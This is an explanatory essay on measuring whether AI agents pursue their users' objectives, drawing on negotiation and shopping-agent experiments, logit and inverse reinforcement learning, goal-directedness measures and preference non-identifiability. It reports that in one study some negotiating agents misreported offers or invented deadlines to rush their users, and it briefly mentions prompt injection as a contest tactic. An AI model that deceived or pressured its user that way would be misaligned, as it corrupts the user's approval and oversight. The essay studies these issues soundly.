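About 41% of participants asked for aggressive bargaining, by dgallitelli's account. Their items were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell, and aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than other buyers, but both differences could easily be chance (p = 0.43 and p = 0.78). Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also stated asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for the asking prices, the difference fell to about a dollar and wasn't significant.

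The agents could certainly follow instructions about style. One employee asked for an exasperated cowboy and got one, in every listing and every counteroffer.

Anthropic's claim that model quality mattered much more than instructions is stronger than its figures support. The estimated effect of aggressive instructions on the chance of a sale (5.2 points) is close to that of Opus (6.6 points), and neither is statistically significant. For buyers, a p-value of 0.78 on a difference of 56 cents implies a margin of error of nearly $4 either way, so aggressive instructions could have saved buyers as much as Opus did without the experiment detecting it. The comparison of models is more precise because it compares people with themselves, while the comparison of styles compares people who asked for aggression with people who didn't.

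An asking price is also an instruction, so adjusting for it, as Anthropic does, removes one of the main ways a person can tell an agent what to aim for. That leaves the effect of tone, and it's not surprising that an agent with a minimum price and an asking price gets little further help from the words "negotiate hard".

### A car negotiation with one goal for everyone

Imas and colleagues asked each participant to write two strategic playbooks, one for an AI agent selling a used Toyota Camry and one for an agent buying it. Without a deal, the seller trades the car in for $18,000 and the buyer pays a dealer $22,000, so a deal creates $4,000 for them to divide. At a price of $19,500, the seller gains $1,500 and the buyer $2,500 compared with making no deal.

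Participants could test their playbooks in simulated negotiations as often as they liked before submitting them. They received a bonus of one thousandth of their average gain in the two roles, so an average gain of $2,000 earned them $2. The bonus was meant to give everyone the same objective. If it did, differences in the results must come from different instructions or chance rather than different tastes.

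The results still varied widely. Bronevetsky (2026) reports, in notes on a talk Imas gave about the study, that 73% of the variation depended on who had written the instructions. In slides, Imas attributes 63% to prompt embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and 16.9% to personal characteristics such as demographics and personality.

Bronevetsky presents the 63% and the 17% as two parts of the 73%, but they add up to 80%, so they presumably overlap. For example, a cautious person may write a cautious playbook, so that the personality test and the embedding both predict the same outcome. On this reading, 73% is roughly the most that anyone could predict from knowing who wrote the two playbooks. The embeddings capture most of it, and the personality tests and demographics capture much less. The remaining 27% would include chance and anything peculiar to one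 pair of playbooks, such as two stubborn agents that never reach a deal.

People who write better playbooks get better results from the same model, and Imas and colleagues call this skill machine fluency. If everyone wants only the bonus, the experiment measures people's competence at giving instructions, not the planner's competence.

But a bonus of a few dollars may not replace what people already want. Someone who thinks it decent to split the gain evenly might well write that into a playbook and accept a slightly smaller bonus. A separate arm of the experiment supports this concern. Pairs of people negotiated over the same car in real time without AI, and their most common outcome was an even split. eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets* reports that about 35% of deals between people were even splits, compared with 14% of deals between agents, and that the variance of outcomes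 was 16.5% higher with agents. eLLMo sells simulated shoppers, so it has an interest in showing that instructions matter, but the abstract of the study's own paper, *Agentic Interactions*, also says that agents' results were at least as dispersed as people's.

The teams may have put less weight on fairness than people do when they bargain for themselves, which would be a changed objective. But the people who bargained for themselves may have split evenly out of caution rather than fairness, since an even split is easy to agree on and failing to agree pays nothing. Delegating itself may also have had an effect, because the people who wrote playbooks had to plan ahead and never dealt with the other side. A third group, whose playbooks other people carried out, would show how much of the drop in even splits comes from the AI and how much from delegating to anyone.

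eLLMo reports that women got worse results than men when they sold the car themselves, but women's agents got better results than men's agents, even though the agents had no information about who had written their playbooks. Women and men had the same payment rule in both arms, so a fixed difference in what they wanted can't easily explain the reversal. The gap probably reversed because bargaining in person and writing instructions take different skills.

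### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Anthropic calls its finding on instructions "somewhat in tension" with the car study. Much of the tension comes from the units, because Anthropic reports an average difference in dollars and Imas and colleagues report shares of variance. If each model represents half of the sellers, a gap of $2.68 adds the square of half the gap, or about 1.8, to the variance. If prices in *Project Deal* had a standard deviation of $20, which is plausible for goods ranging from ping-pong balls to a snowboard, the total variance would be 400 and the model's share would be less than half a percent.

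The two experiments also represent the instructions differently. An embedding covers the whole playbook, including the opening offer, the limits and the order of concessions. Anthropic had Claude read each interview and judge whether the person had asked for aggression, and a single yes-or-no answer can't explain much. The instructions in Anthropic's experiment probably also varied less, because the same model interviewed everyone with the same aim.

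People who compete at writing prompts try far stranger things. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes an international contest in which people designed and refined prompts for negotiating agents. An MIT Sloan article about the contest lists prompt injection among the highly effective strategies. Prompt injection means slipping commands into a message in the hope that the other side's AI obeys them. Presumably no one at Anthropic asked for that when selling to a colleague.

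In *Project Deal*, Anthropic compared its best model with its smallest, about as wide a gap as one company's current products allow. For the car study, Imas's slides say only that better models made "not much of a difference", without a figure, so this is the weakest of the study's findings. The car game also gives a better model less to do, because the experimenter chooses the opponent and there is only one car. In *Project Deal*, agents had to find trading partners among more than 500 items, and Opus's clearest advantage was in the number of deals it made. Skill at spotting such opportunities would not help a model in the car game.

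Even the side of the table matters. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models negotiate over real products such as phones, cars and houses, with every model playing buyer and seller against every other. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9. An experimenter who had swapped only the buyers would have concluded that models hardly matter. (The effects in *Project Deal* were about the same on both sides, so this asymmetry may be specific to these models or to this kind of market.)

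Neither *Project Deal* nor the car study shows whether instructions or models matter more in general. To compare them directly, researchers could give a few hundred of the car playbooks to both Opus and Haiku, run each pairing of playbook and model against the same opponents, and report the differences in dollars.

### Buyers with money to spend

Zhu and colleagues also found that buyer agents with larger budgets got smaller discounts, which looks more like a changed objective. They had told every agent to get the lowest possible price within its budget and not to reveal the budget unless necessary. Budgets ranged from 80% of the wholesale cost to 120% of the retail price, and the discounts at the best and worst budget levels differed by nearly 9 percentage points. When the budget was at or above the retail price, agents tended to accept the seller's offer as soon as they could afford it,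 which Zhu and colleagues call early settlement.

A buyer who wants the lowest price has no reason to pay more just because it can afford to. Agents that do so may be departing from the stated objective, or they may just be bad at bargaining.

Part of the gap may not come from the agent's aims or skill. Suppose a product has a retail price of $1,000 and a wholesale cost of $800, and an agent usually settles at $950. With a budget of $1,200, it pays $950, a 5% discount. With a budget of $900, it has to refuse $950, so any deal within its budget has a discount of at least 10%. If the averages cover only completed deals, the tighter budget at least doubles the discount even though the agent is the same.

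For a product that retails at $1,000, a fairer test compares a budget of $1,000 with one of $1,200, because an agent that never pays more than the retail price has the same options under both. Zhu and colleagues found that some agents with the larger budget paid more than the retail price, often after telling the seller their budget when asked. GPT-4.1, o4-mini, o3 and the two DeepSeek models never did this, while the other models, mostly weaker ones, all did to some degree. Overpayment looks like a failure of competence, because it is hard to think of a trade-off that would make someone want to pay $1,100 for a product listed at $1,000.

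Early settlement is harder to classify. There is some evidence that it departs from the instructed objective. It has a consistent direction, and the same agents got bigger discounts when money was tight, which suggests that they could bargain when they had to. They acted as if any price under the budget was about equally good, although the instruction was to prefer lower prices. Someone who gave such an agent a generous limit would in effect be telling it to care less about price.

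A lack of skill could be the cause, since a model might misread a spending limit as a target. The sellers could also be responsible, because they were AI models too, and information about a large budget would give them good reason to concede less. The 9-point gap is also an average over all the models, so the weaker ones may account for much of it.

A further experiment could separate these explanations. Experimenters would replace the seller with a script that always gives another 5% if the buyer asks, so that only the buyer's behaviour can change. They would then tell the buyer that the budget is a ceiling, that the user will keep whatever is left, and that each dollar saved is worth the same at any budget. If the buyer now keeps asking, it had misunderstood the instruction. If it still stops early with a large budget and bargains hard with a small one, it is applying its own trade-off.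 On the evidence so far, I think "departure" is slightly more likely to be the wrong word for the overpayment than for the early settlement, but the experiment that would confirm this hasn't been run.

### When the user stays in the conversation

In all three experiments, the person had no say once the bargaining began. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested what changes when the user stays involved. They ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models, holding the game and the user's preferences fixed. In one condition, the agent received a written description of the preferences. In another, it could consult a user, played by a second AI model, who also had to approve the final deal.

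Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average than agents without one. There was no gain when the user was passive and replied only with phrases such as "I'll leave it to you". When the user took part in the opening consultation and then became passive, the gain was 7.0%.

The gain also varied by model, from 19.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.7% for Claude Sonnet 5, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Swapping one of these models for the other would therefore give different results depending on whether a user was present. *Project Deal* might have found a different gap between Opus and Haiku if the agents had been able to check with their owners, although real employees may not behave like a simulated user.

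The payoffs in these games are fixed in advance, so a higher payout reflects greater competence. But in 14.3% of games with a user, the agent also misbehaved towards that user, for example by misreporting the other side's offer or inventing a deadline to hurry the user into accepting. An AI judge identified these cases, so the rate is approximate. A user who believes a false deadline may approve a deal they would otherwise have turned down, so the approval reflects the agent's pressure as well as the user's wishes.

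This misbehaviour did not correlate with payouts, so an experimenter who swapped models and recorded only prices would miss it. They would also need to save what each agent told its user and check it against the offers the other side actually made.

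## Inferring a team's objective from its choices

A model swap can show that two planners book different hotels, but not what trade-offs either planner was making. To estimate a trade-off in euros per minute from the bookings, an experimenter has to make an assumption about how objectives lead to choices. The revealed objective is the one that best explains the choices under that assumption.

### From bookings to a trade-off weight

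The standard assumption is the conditional logit model, which the economist Daniel McFadden published in 1974. It gives each option a score based on its attributes and adds a random amount for everything the score leaves out. The chooser takes the option with the highest total. For Ana's hotels, the score of hotel $j$ could be

$$V_j = -a \cdot \text{price}_j - b \cdot \text{minutes}_j$$

If the random amounts follow a particular standard distribution (type I extreme value), the probability of booking hotel $j$ is

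$$P(j) = \frac{e^{V_j}}{\sum_k e^{V_k}}$$

Here $a$ is how much one more euro lowers the score, and $b$ is how much one more minute lowers it. Ana's trade-off weight is $b/a$.

Suppose a planner books from the same four hotels 1,000 times and picks Q 423 times, P 232 times, R 190 times and S 155 times. In this model, the logarithm of the ratio between two hotels' bookings equals the difference between their scores. This gives $\ln(423/232) = 0.60 = 13b - 100a$ for Q against P, and $\ln(423/190) = 0.80 = 120a - 8b$ for Q against R. The solution is $a = 0.02$ and $b = 0.2$, so this planner pays 10 euros per minute. As a check, the model predicts that the logarithm for Q against S is $20a + 3b = 1.0$, and the bookings give 1.00.

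Multiplying both coefficients by five leaves the weight at 10 euros per minute, but the planner then books Q 93% of the time instead of 42%. It has the same objective and pursues it more consistently. This is why Kireyev warns against comparing raw coefficients between models.

A planner that books Q every time is harder to measure because any weight between 7.69 and 15 explains its choices equally well. The experimenter has to change the prices until the planner books something else. If it switches from Q to R when R's price falls from 485 euros to 475, its weight is between 9.4 and 10.6. Real studies vary many attributes at random and use software to find the coefficients that make the observed choices most probable.

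The formula for the score is also an assumption. Of the 21 models in *PriceBench* that clearly avoided high prices, 10 better fitted a version in which each extra dollar lowers the score by the same amount, 10 better fitted one in which each doubling of the price does, and one was a tie. Neither version can represent the slight preference several models showed for fairly cheap hotels over the very cheapest, perhaps because they took a very low price as a sign of poor quality.

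Even the number of options per task affects the estimated coefficients. When Kireyev went from two hotels per task to three, GPT-5.4's coefficient on the logarithm of price shrank in magnitude from −7.02 to −4.91, while Qwen3 30B-A3B's grew from −0.40 to −2.20. The order of the models stayed similar (a rank correlation of 0.88).

### What shopping agents weigh

The ACES experiments apply this method to shopping. ACES (Agentic e-CommercE Simulator) is a mock online shop built by Allouah and colleagues. The weights below come from the October 2025 version of their paper. The agent sees a screenshot of eight products from real Amazon listings, arranged in two rows of four, and puts one in the cart without seeing any other pages. It is told to find a good product of a given type, such as a stapler or a washing machine. It is also told that the customer has no particular requirements, so it should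 judge what would suit a typical person.

The researchers first shuffled only the products' positions, 1,000 times for each of eight product types. Some staplers never sold. Claude Sonnet 4 bought the Fitbit Inspire in 45% of its fitness-watch runs, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bought it in about 25%.

To find out why, they generated 500 new pages for each type of product. On each page they shuffled the positions, altered the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and attached tags at random: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick", or a warning that only a few were left. Because chance decided all of this, a product with an Overall Pick tag was no better on average than one without. The model also gave each product its own constant, which absorbs brand and anything else that stayed the same. These are the coefficients:

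| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row (against bottom row) | 1.224 | 1.045 | 0.344 |
| First column (against fourth) | −0.297 | 1.122 | −0.264 |
| Second column | 0.557 | 0.019 | −0.742 |
| Third column | 0.416 | −0.013 | 0.162 |
| Sponsored tag | −0.135 | −0.248 | −0.263 |
| Overall Pick tag | 1.060 | 0.802 | 1.897 |
| Scarcity tag | −0.076 | −0.105 | −0.342 |
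| Logarithm of price | −1.623 | −1.612 | −2.190 |
| Rating (per star) | 4.913 | 8.300 | 5.388 |
| Logarithm of number of reviews | 0.415 | 0.739 | 0.501 |

A coefficient $\beta$ multiplies the odds of a purchase by $e^{\beta}$. For Claude Sonnet 4, the coefficient on the Overall Pick tag is 1.060, so the tag multiplies the odds by about 2.9. If the model would otherwise buy a product 10% of the time, the tag raises the odds from 1/9 to 2.9/9, which is a probability of 24.3%. From the same 10% baseline, the tag raises the probability to 19.9% for GPT-4.1 and 42.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

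Dividing an attribute's weight by the price coefficient shows how much more the planner will pay for that attribute. For an extra tenth of a star, Gemini 2.5 Flash will accept a price about 28% higher, Claude Sonnet 4 about 35% and GPT-4.1 about 67%. For twice as many reviews, they will accept increases of 17%, 19% and 37%, respectively. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 have nearly identical price coefficients, so price sensitivity alone barely distinguishes them.

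For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, placing a product in the top row offsets roughly a doubling of its price. Position doesn't change what the customer receives, so these weights are better treated as a defect in how the planner pursues its objective. In a real shop, though, the defect steers purchases toward the products the platform chooses to put in the top row, and the platform may sell that space.

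The Overall Pick tag is harder to classify. A planner that values quality might reasonably treat the shop's endorsement as evidence of it, so the coefficient reflects both the planner's objective and its beliefs. The same is true of ratings. GPT-4.1 may put more weight on quality than Gemini 2.5 Flash does, or it may just treat reviews as more reliable evidence of quality.

Product descriptions also affect the choices. The researchers had a second AI model rewrite one product's description without inventing features, then reran the same 200 shuffled pages. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Most rewrites made no significant difference, but one mousepad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1. Only the description had changed, so the product constants, which look like tastes for particular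 products, partly measure a response to wording.

### Updates and instructions

An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed its position bias and shifted its purchases. In the logit, this reversal appears as a change in the sign of the top-row weight. A customer whose shopping app adopted the update would have started getting different products for the same request.

In a later poster, Allouah and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview and report the same general pattern: the models prefer products that are cheaper, better rated, more reviewed and endorsed, tend to avoid those tagged as sponsored, and differ in which positions they favour. The poster gives the directions of the weights but not their sizes, so it doesn't show whether the newer models have become more similar in how much they will pay for a better rating.

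The October paper also tests two variations on the prompt, which help show how much control the customer has. Telling the models to ignore position hardly reduced its effect. Telling them to ignore position and prioritise price made them much more sensitive to price and less influenced by the Overall Pick tag, but some of the position effect remained. The customer's instructions therefore changed the trade-offs among products but largely failed to remove the position effect, even when they explicitly told the models to ignore position. The effect also persisted when the researchers replaced the screenshot with a plain list of product data, which rules out the way the models read web pages as the cause.

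Apart from these variations, the instruction in ACES is nearly empty. To measure a team, an experimenter would fit the weights separately for each pairing of instruction and planner, then compare how much changing the instruction and changing the planner each affect the price the team will pay for an extra tenth of a star.

### Is it preference or just carelessness?

A low weight on ratings could mean that a planner doesn't care about them or that it doesn't notice them. Allouah and colleagues' tests with one clearly best product, in which the products differ only in price or only in rating, help to separate the two. They ran these tests on seven models: Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 Flash. The three models with fitted weights missed the best product this often:

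| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| One product 1% cheaper | 0.5% | 9.3% | 1.0% |
| One product 10% cheaper | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| One product rated 0.1 higher | 28.7% | 15.1% | 0.0% |
| Random prices, close together | 8.3% | 12.6% | 0.8% |
| Random prices, far apart | 4.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 missed the slightly better rating almost twice as often as GPT-4.1, so inattention may explain part of the gap between their rating weights. Gemini 2.5 Flash never missed it but still gave ratings much less weight than GPT-4.1 did, so that gap seems to reflect a real difference in trade-offs.

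All three models did well when the customer stated a requirement that only one product met, such as a budget, a colour or a brand. The only failures came from Claude Sonnet 4, which picked the wrong colour in 3.8% of trials.

Some of the choices counted as failures may not have been mistakes. When the researchers read the models' explanations, they found that a model sometimes treated all the products as the same, and sometimes identified the best one but passed it over without giving a reason. In other cases, a model did give a reason, such as that it had chosen the "standard" price. A careful shopper might also distrust an oddly cheap copy of an otherwise identical product.

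The tests also expose a limit of the fitted weights. Put Gemini 2.5 Flash's rating coefficient into the logit formula, and a product rated 0.1 higher than seven identical ones should win only about 20% of the time. In the test it won every time. The model is evidently far more consistent when the products differ in one respect than when they differ in six, whereas the logit assumes one level of consistency throughout. The weights therefore describe choices on pages like those in the experiment, and an experimenter who wants to know about hotels should fit them on hotels. (The researchers also ran these models without extended reasoning, which changed some of the trade-offs in *PriceBench* considerably.)

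### When one choice depends on another

The logit treats every booking as a separate event, but many tasks are sequences in which an early step matters only because of what it makes possible later. Suppose Ana's planner also books her train. The late train costs 40 euros and arrives after Q's reception closes, so she would have to stay at P. The planner books the early train, which costs 60 euros, and then books Q.

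If we consider only the train, the team either wasted 20 euros or prefers early trains. But over the whole trip, it spent 460 euros instead of 340 to save 13 minutes of walking, which makes sense for anyone willing to pay at least 9.23 euros per minute saved.

Inverse reinforcement learning does this second kind of accounting. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, and looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The inverse problem starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023), in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, use a common version called maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. It assumes that the probability of a whole sequence of steps $\zeta$ grows exponentially with its total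 reward:

$$P(\zeta) \propto e^{R(\zeta)}, \qquad R(\zeta) = \theta_1 \phi_1(\zeta) + \theta_2 \phi_2(\zeta) + \dots$$

The $\phi$s are totals for the sequence, such as euros spent and minutes walked, and the $\theta$s are the weights on them. This is essentially the conditional logit with trips in place of hotels. To fit it, the experimenter guesses the weights, works out what trips they would produce, and compares the average totals with those of the real trips. If the simulated trips involve more walking than the real ones, the guess puts too little weight on minutes walked. The experimenter adjusts the weights and repeats the comparison until the totals match.

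The same behaviour can still fit more than one reward function, and some situations reveal much less than others. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) illustrates this with a person walking to a target in a maze. The inferred reward function changes with the maze's layout, even though the target never moves. The paper therefore lets the AI partner choose the layout by opening doors, so that each new maze tests what earlier ones left unresolved. In the experiments, this gave a much better estimate than watching the person in one fixed maze. Varying Ana's shortlist would help in the same way, since a list that always leaves out R can't reveal a weight above 15.

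### How strongly behaviour points to an objective

Inverse reinforcement learning returns a best-fitting reward function even for a planner that picks hotels at random. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), introduced in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), measures how well a given objective predicts behaviour. The measure is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that attributing goals is justified when it helps prediction.

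To compute it for some utility function $U$ (a numerical version of an objective), take every level of success that a chooser could reach on $U$, from hopeless to perfect. At each level, construct the most random behaviour that achieves it, so as not to assume anything beyond that level of success. Then find which of these behaviours best predicts what the chooser really does, and subtract the accuracy of a uniformly random guess. For a single decision with $n$ options:

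$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^*} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log \pi^*(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

The chooser sees situation $s$ and picks $d$. Its real behaviour is $\pi$, and $\pi^*$ ranges over the constructed behaviours. For a series of decisions, the terms are summed.

In their example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Among behaviours that pursue cheese with varying success, the best predictor of the mouse is the one that also goes the right way 80% of the time. Its average log probability is $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 = -0.50$, compared with $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$ for a coin toss. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG for cheese. A mouse that always went to the cheese would be perfectly predictable and score $0 - (-0.69) = 0.69$, the maximum for a choice between two options.

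Doubling all the utilities leaves the score unchanged, because the measure adjusts the level of success to fit. A chooser that can't affect an outcome scores zero for it. A mouse that moves away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, since "avoids cheese" predicts it just as well. MacDermott and colleagues mention that this could be fixed by making the score negative when the chooser does worse than chance.

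An easy goal yields a low score even for a perfect performer, because reaching a goal is weak evidence of trying to reach it when many behaviours would succeed. In a small simulated world with a cliff, the best possible behaviour scored lower and lower for reaching the target area as the researchers widened it from one square to four. The simulated agent still scored highly for the narrower goal of reaching the nearest target squares, because it always went there.

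### Scoring a team against rival objectives

One could use MEG to assess whether a team is pursuing what the person asked for by scoring the team's behaviour against the stated objective and some alternatives. This proposal is untested, and MacDermott and colleagues tried MEG only on simulated agents in small grids.

Suppose an experimenter offers Ana's team many pairs of hotels. In each pair, one hotel is ten minutes closer than the other. The closer hotel costs 80 euros more in half of the pairs and 160 euros more in the other half. Ana has said that she will pay up to 12 euros per minute, or 120 euros for ten minutes, so she wants the closer hotel when it costs 80 euros more and the cheaper one when the difference is 160 euros.

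Planner A books what she wants 80% of the time at either price gap. Planner B books the cheaper hotel 80% of the time at either price gap. With the negative sign for doing worse than chance, their scores are:

| | Ana's 12 euros per minute | Lowest price | Shortest walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner A | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Planner B | 0.00 | 0.18 | −0.19 |

Planner A pursues Ana's wishes as the mouse pursued the cheese. Planner B books what she wants exactly half of the time, but its behaviour gives no evidence that her stated weight had any effect. If scores were unsigned, "shortest walk" would score 0.19 for planner B and look like the best explanation of its behaviour, even though it avoids short walks.

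The scores are averages per booking, so the evidence grows as bookings accumulate. If planner A kept booking at these rates, its choices after 20 bookings would be about 33 times as likely under Ana's objective as under "lowest price" ($e^{20 \times 0.175}$). But the experimenter has to offer pairs of hotels that the two objectives rank differently. If the closer hotel had always cost 160 euros more, both objectives would have ranked the same hotel first every time and received the same score.

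Suppose a planner always follows Ana's instructions, booking the cheaper hotel when she says "cheap" and the closer one when she says "close". She says each half of the time, so the planner looks aimless if it is scored only on the hotels it books. MacDermott and colleagues point out that for such agents the utility function has to cover the instruction too. The objective is then "the hotel that matches the request", and the planner gets the full 0.69.

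The experimenter should also list the rival objectives in advance. MEG can search a family of utility functions for the one with the highest score, but if the family is rich enough, any fixed pattern of choices maximises some function in it. A low score on every listed objective could mean that the team is incompetent or that it is pursuing something not on the list, such as a chain's loyalty points.

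### One objective for the team or one for each member

Treating the team as a single chooser, as we have so far, can produce an inferred weight that neither member holds. Suppose Ana values a minute at 5 euros and her planner uses a weight of 20. From the original four hotels, it shortlists the two best by that weight, R and Q. Ana would have preferred P, but it isn't on the shortlist, so she picks Q, which has a total of 460 at her weight, against 540 for R. An outsider who sees only that the team booked Q from the four hotels infers a weight between 7.69 and 15.

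An experimenter with records of who did what can fit an objective to each member. Ana's choice of Q over R implies that her weight is below 15. The planner's choice to list R rather than P implies that its weight is above 10.48, because R costs 220 euros more and saves 21 minutes. These ranges are wide, but both are correct, and more shortlists would narrow them.

Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning infers objectives from sequences of actions. This is difficult because each member's behaviour depends on what they expect of the others. Many methods assume that the members know one another's objectives and have settled into a stable pattern. Wu and colleagues drop that assumption because new teammates usually have to work out each other's aims as they go.

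The method starts with a list of typical profiles, each with its own reward function. In a rescue team, one profile might put the most weight on searching for victims and another on treating them. The first stage goes through the record step by step and estimates how likely each profile would have seemed, for every member, to a teammate watching. It raises the probability of profiles that fit the member's latest action. The second stage fits a reward function to each member separately, simulating the others according to those changing probabilities.

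In a simulated search-and-rescue task with two players, this method recovered the reward functions that the researchers had given the players, provided the list contained profiles close to the true ones. When the list included profiles with the opposite goals, the fitting did not converge. This is a serious weakness for studying a person working with an AI planner, because nobody knows the right profiles beforehand.

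A further problem is that the planner that listed R and Q may have no preference for short walks and may only have been guessing at Ana's. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, models this case. In the model, a human and a robot share one reward function, which only the human knows. The robot is defined to have no objective of its own. It tries to maximise the human's reward and has to learn what that is from what the human does. Kleine Büning and colleagues study a variant in which the two act at the same time and the human can make mistakes but chooses better actions with exponentially higher probability, much as in the logit.

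A planner built this way might start by assigning equal probability to Ana's weight being 5 or 20. The average is 12.5, and at that weight Q and R are the two best hotels, so the planner lists them. Ana picks Q. If her choices are as noisy as those in the logit example, with $a = 0.02$, she would pick Q over R 83% of the time with a weight of 5 and 31% of the time with a weight of 20. The planner therefore raises the probability that her weight is 5 to 73%. Its average drops to about 9.1, and its next shortlist is Q and P.

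The planner with a fixed weight of 20 would offer Q and R again. In both cases the first shortlist is the same, and fitting a separate objective to the planner after one booking would give the same result. How the planner responds to Ana's choices begins to show whether it is guessing her objective or applying a trade-off of its own.

Even the planner with no objective of its own has a planner effect. If we replace it with one that starts out 90% sure that Ana's weight is 5, the new planner's average for her weight is 6.5, so P is at the top of the first shortlist and Ana gets the hotel she prefers. The two planners differ only in what they initially assume about Ana.

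## Why choices alone cannot show whose objective it is

Every trade-off weight in the previous section depends on an assumed choice rule, such as the logit. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour reveals nothing about an objective without some assumption of this kind.

### Any objective fits any behaviour

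What someone does depends on what they want and on how they turn wants into actions. The planning map is the second part, a function that takes an objective and returns behaviour. It includes the person's skill, biases, mistakes and false beliefs. (Armstrong and Mindermann call this function a planner, but it is not an AI planner.)

A person's behaviour $\pi$ is what they would do in every possible situation. An explanation of $\pi$ is a pair $(p, U)$ of a planning map and an objective for which $p(U) = \pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows $\pi$ perfectly, so a shortage of data isn't the problem.

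Their theorem is that for any behaviour $\pi$ and any objective $U$, some planning map $p$ gives $p(U) = \pi$. To prove it, let $p$ be the map that returns $\pi$ whatever objective it receives. Someone who always books Q may therefore want Q, or may want to sleep on a park bench and have a planning map that leads to Q whatever they want.

They describe three degenerate explanations that fit any behaviour at all:

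- The person wants nothing. The objective gives every action a zero, and the map returns the observed behaviour anyway.
- The person wants exactly what they do. The objective gives 1 to each action they take and 0 to every other action, and the map picks the action with the highest score. On this account nobody ever makes a mistake.
- The person wants anything except what they do. The objective gives −1 to each action they take and 0 to the rest, and the map picks the lowest score. Now everything they do is a mistake.

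A fourth construction starts from a sensible explanation and reverses both halves. Define $-p$ as the map that treats every objective as if it were the opposite one, so that $(-p)(U) = p(-U)$. Then

$$(-p)(-U) = p(U) = \pi$$

Ana's behaviour would look the same whether she likes low prices and short walks and is good at finding them, or likes high prices and long walks and always fails to get them.

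These ambiguities would matter to an assistant that acted on its guess about the objective. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that, whatever the assistant does, some objective that fits the evidence makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

### Why preferring simpler explanations doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann spend most of the paper explaining why we can't just dismiss these explanations as silly and choose the simplest one that fits. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something.

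Any explanation of Ana's behaviour contains a program for it, because running the map on the objective produces the behaviour. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. A degenerate explanation adds only a few lines to that shortest program, such as "give 1 to whatever this program does and 0 to everything else". Degenerate explanations are therefore among the simplest.

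The true explanation is probably longer, because it has to separate what people want from the mistakes they make. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would need to specify how much of each offer was error, which the offers alone don't show. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true explanation is longer. Their evidence is that judgements about what is rational differ between cultures, between people and even within one person, so people must base them on something besides the behaviour.

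The sign-reversed explanation doesn't depend on the conjecture. It adds little more than two minus signs to the true explanation, so a preference for simplicity barely distinguishes the two.

All of this assumes a reasonable programming language. In a language with a one-character name for the true explanation, the true explanation would be the simplest, but nobody could design that language without already knowing the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider counting a program's running time, and requiring the objective and the map to be about equally complex. The second rule would exclude the three degenerate explanations, but the two expect that others, with the complexity spread more evenly, would replace them.

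### Three explanations of one booking

The theorem is about a person acting alone. The next few paragraphs apply it to a team, which is reasoning from the theorem rather than a published result. For a team, the objective is Ana's, and the planning map is everything between her objective and the booking, including how she words the instruction and what the AI planner does with it.

Suppose she asks for a hotel near the venue and the team books R, the expensive one four minutes away.

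| Ana's objective | What the AI planner does |
|---|---|
| She values a minute at 20 euros, so R is best for her | Serves her objective |
| She doesn't care which hotel she gets | Favours expensive hotels |
| She values a minute at 5 euros, so P is best for her | Misreads "near" as "as near as possible" |

All three explanations predict R, so seeing the team book R another hundred times at the same prices would not distinguish them. Which one is true matters to Ana, because in the first case the planner has done its job, while in the third it has left her 115 euros worse off by her own reckoning (540 against 425). The second is a version of the degenerate explanation in which the person wants nothing.

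Armstrong and Mindermann come closest to discussing a human-AI team in an appendix about AI systems that change how a person behaves. In the case where Ana valued a minute at 5 euros, talked the trip over with the planner and then asked for R, there are two possible explanations. Her objective may always have had two parts, a weight of 5 without the conversation and 20 after it, so that she has acted rationally throughout. Or her weight may still be 5, and the conversation has disrupted the link between what she wants and what she asks for. Armstrong and Mindermann call the second case overriding, and propose to detect it by the loss that the new behaviour causes under the person's objective. For Ana, that loss would be the same 115 euros if her weight is still 5, but zero under the two-part objective, so the experimenter has to choose between the explanations before running the test.

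### What varied instructions and model swaps add

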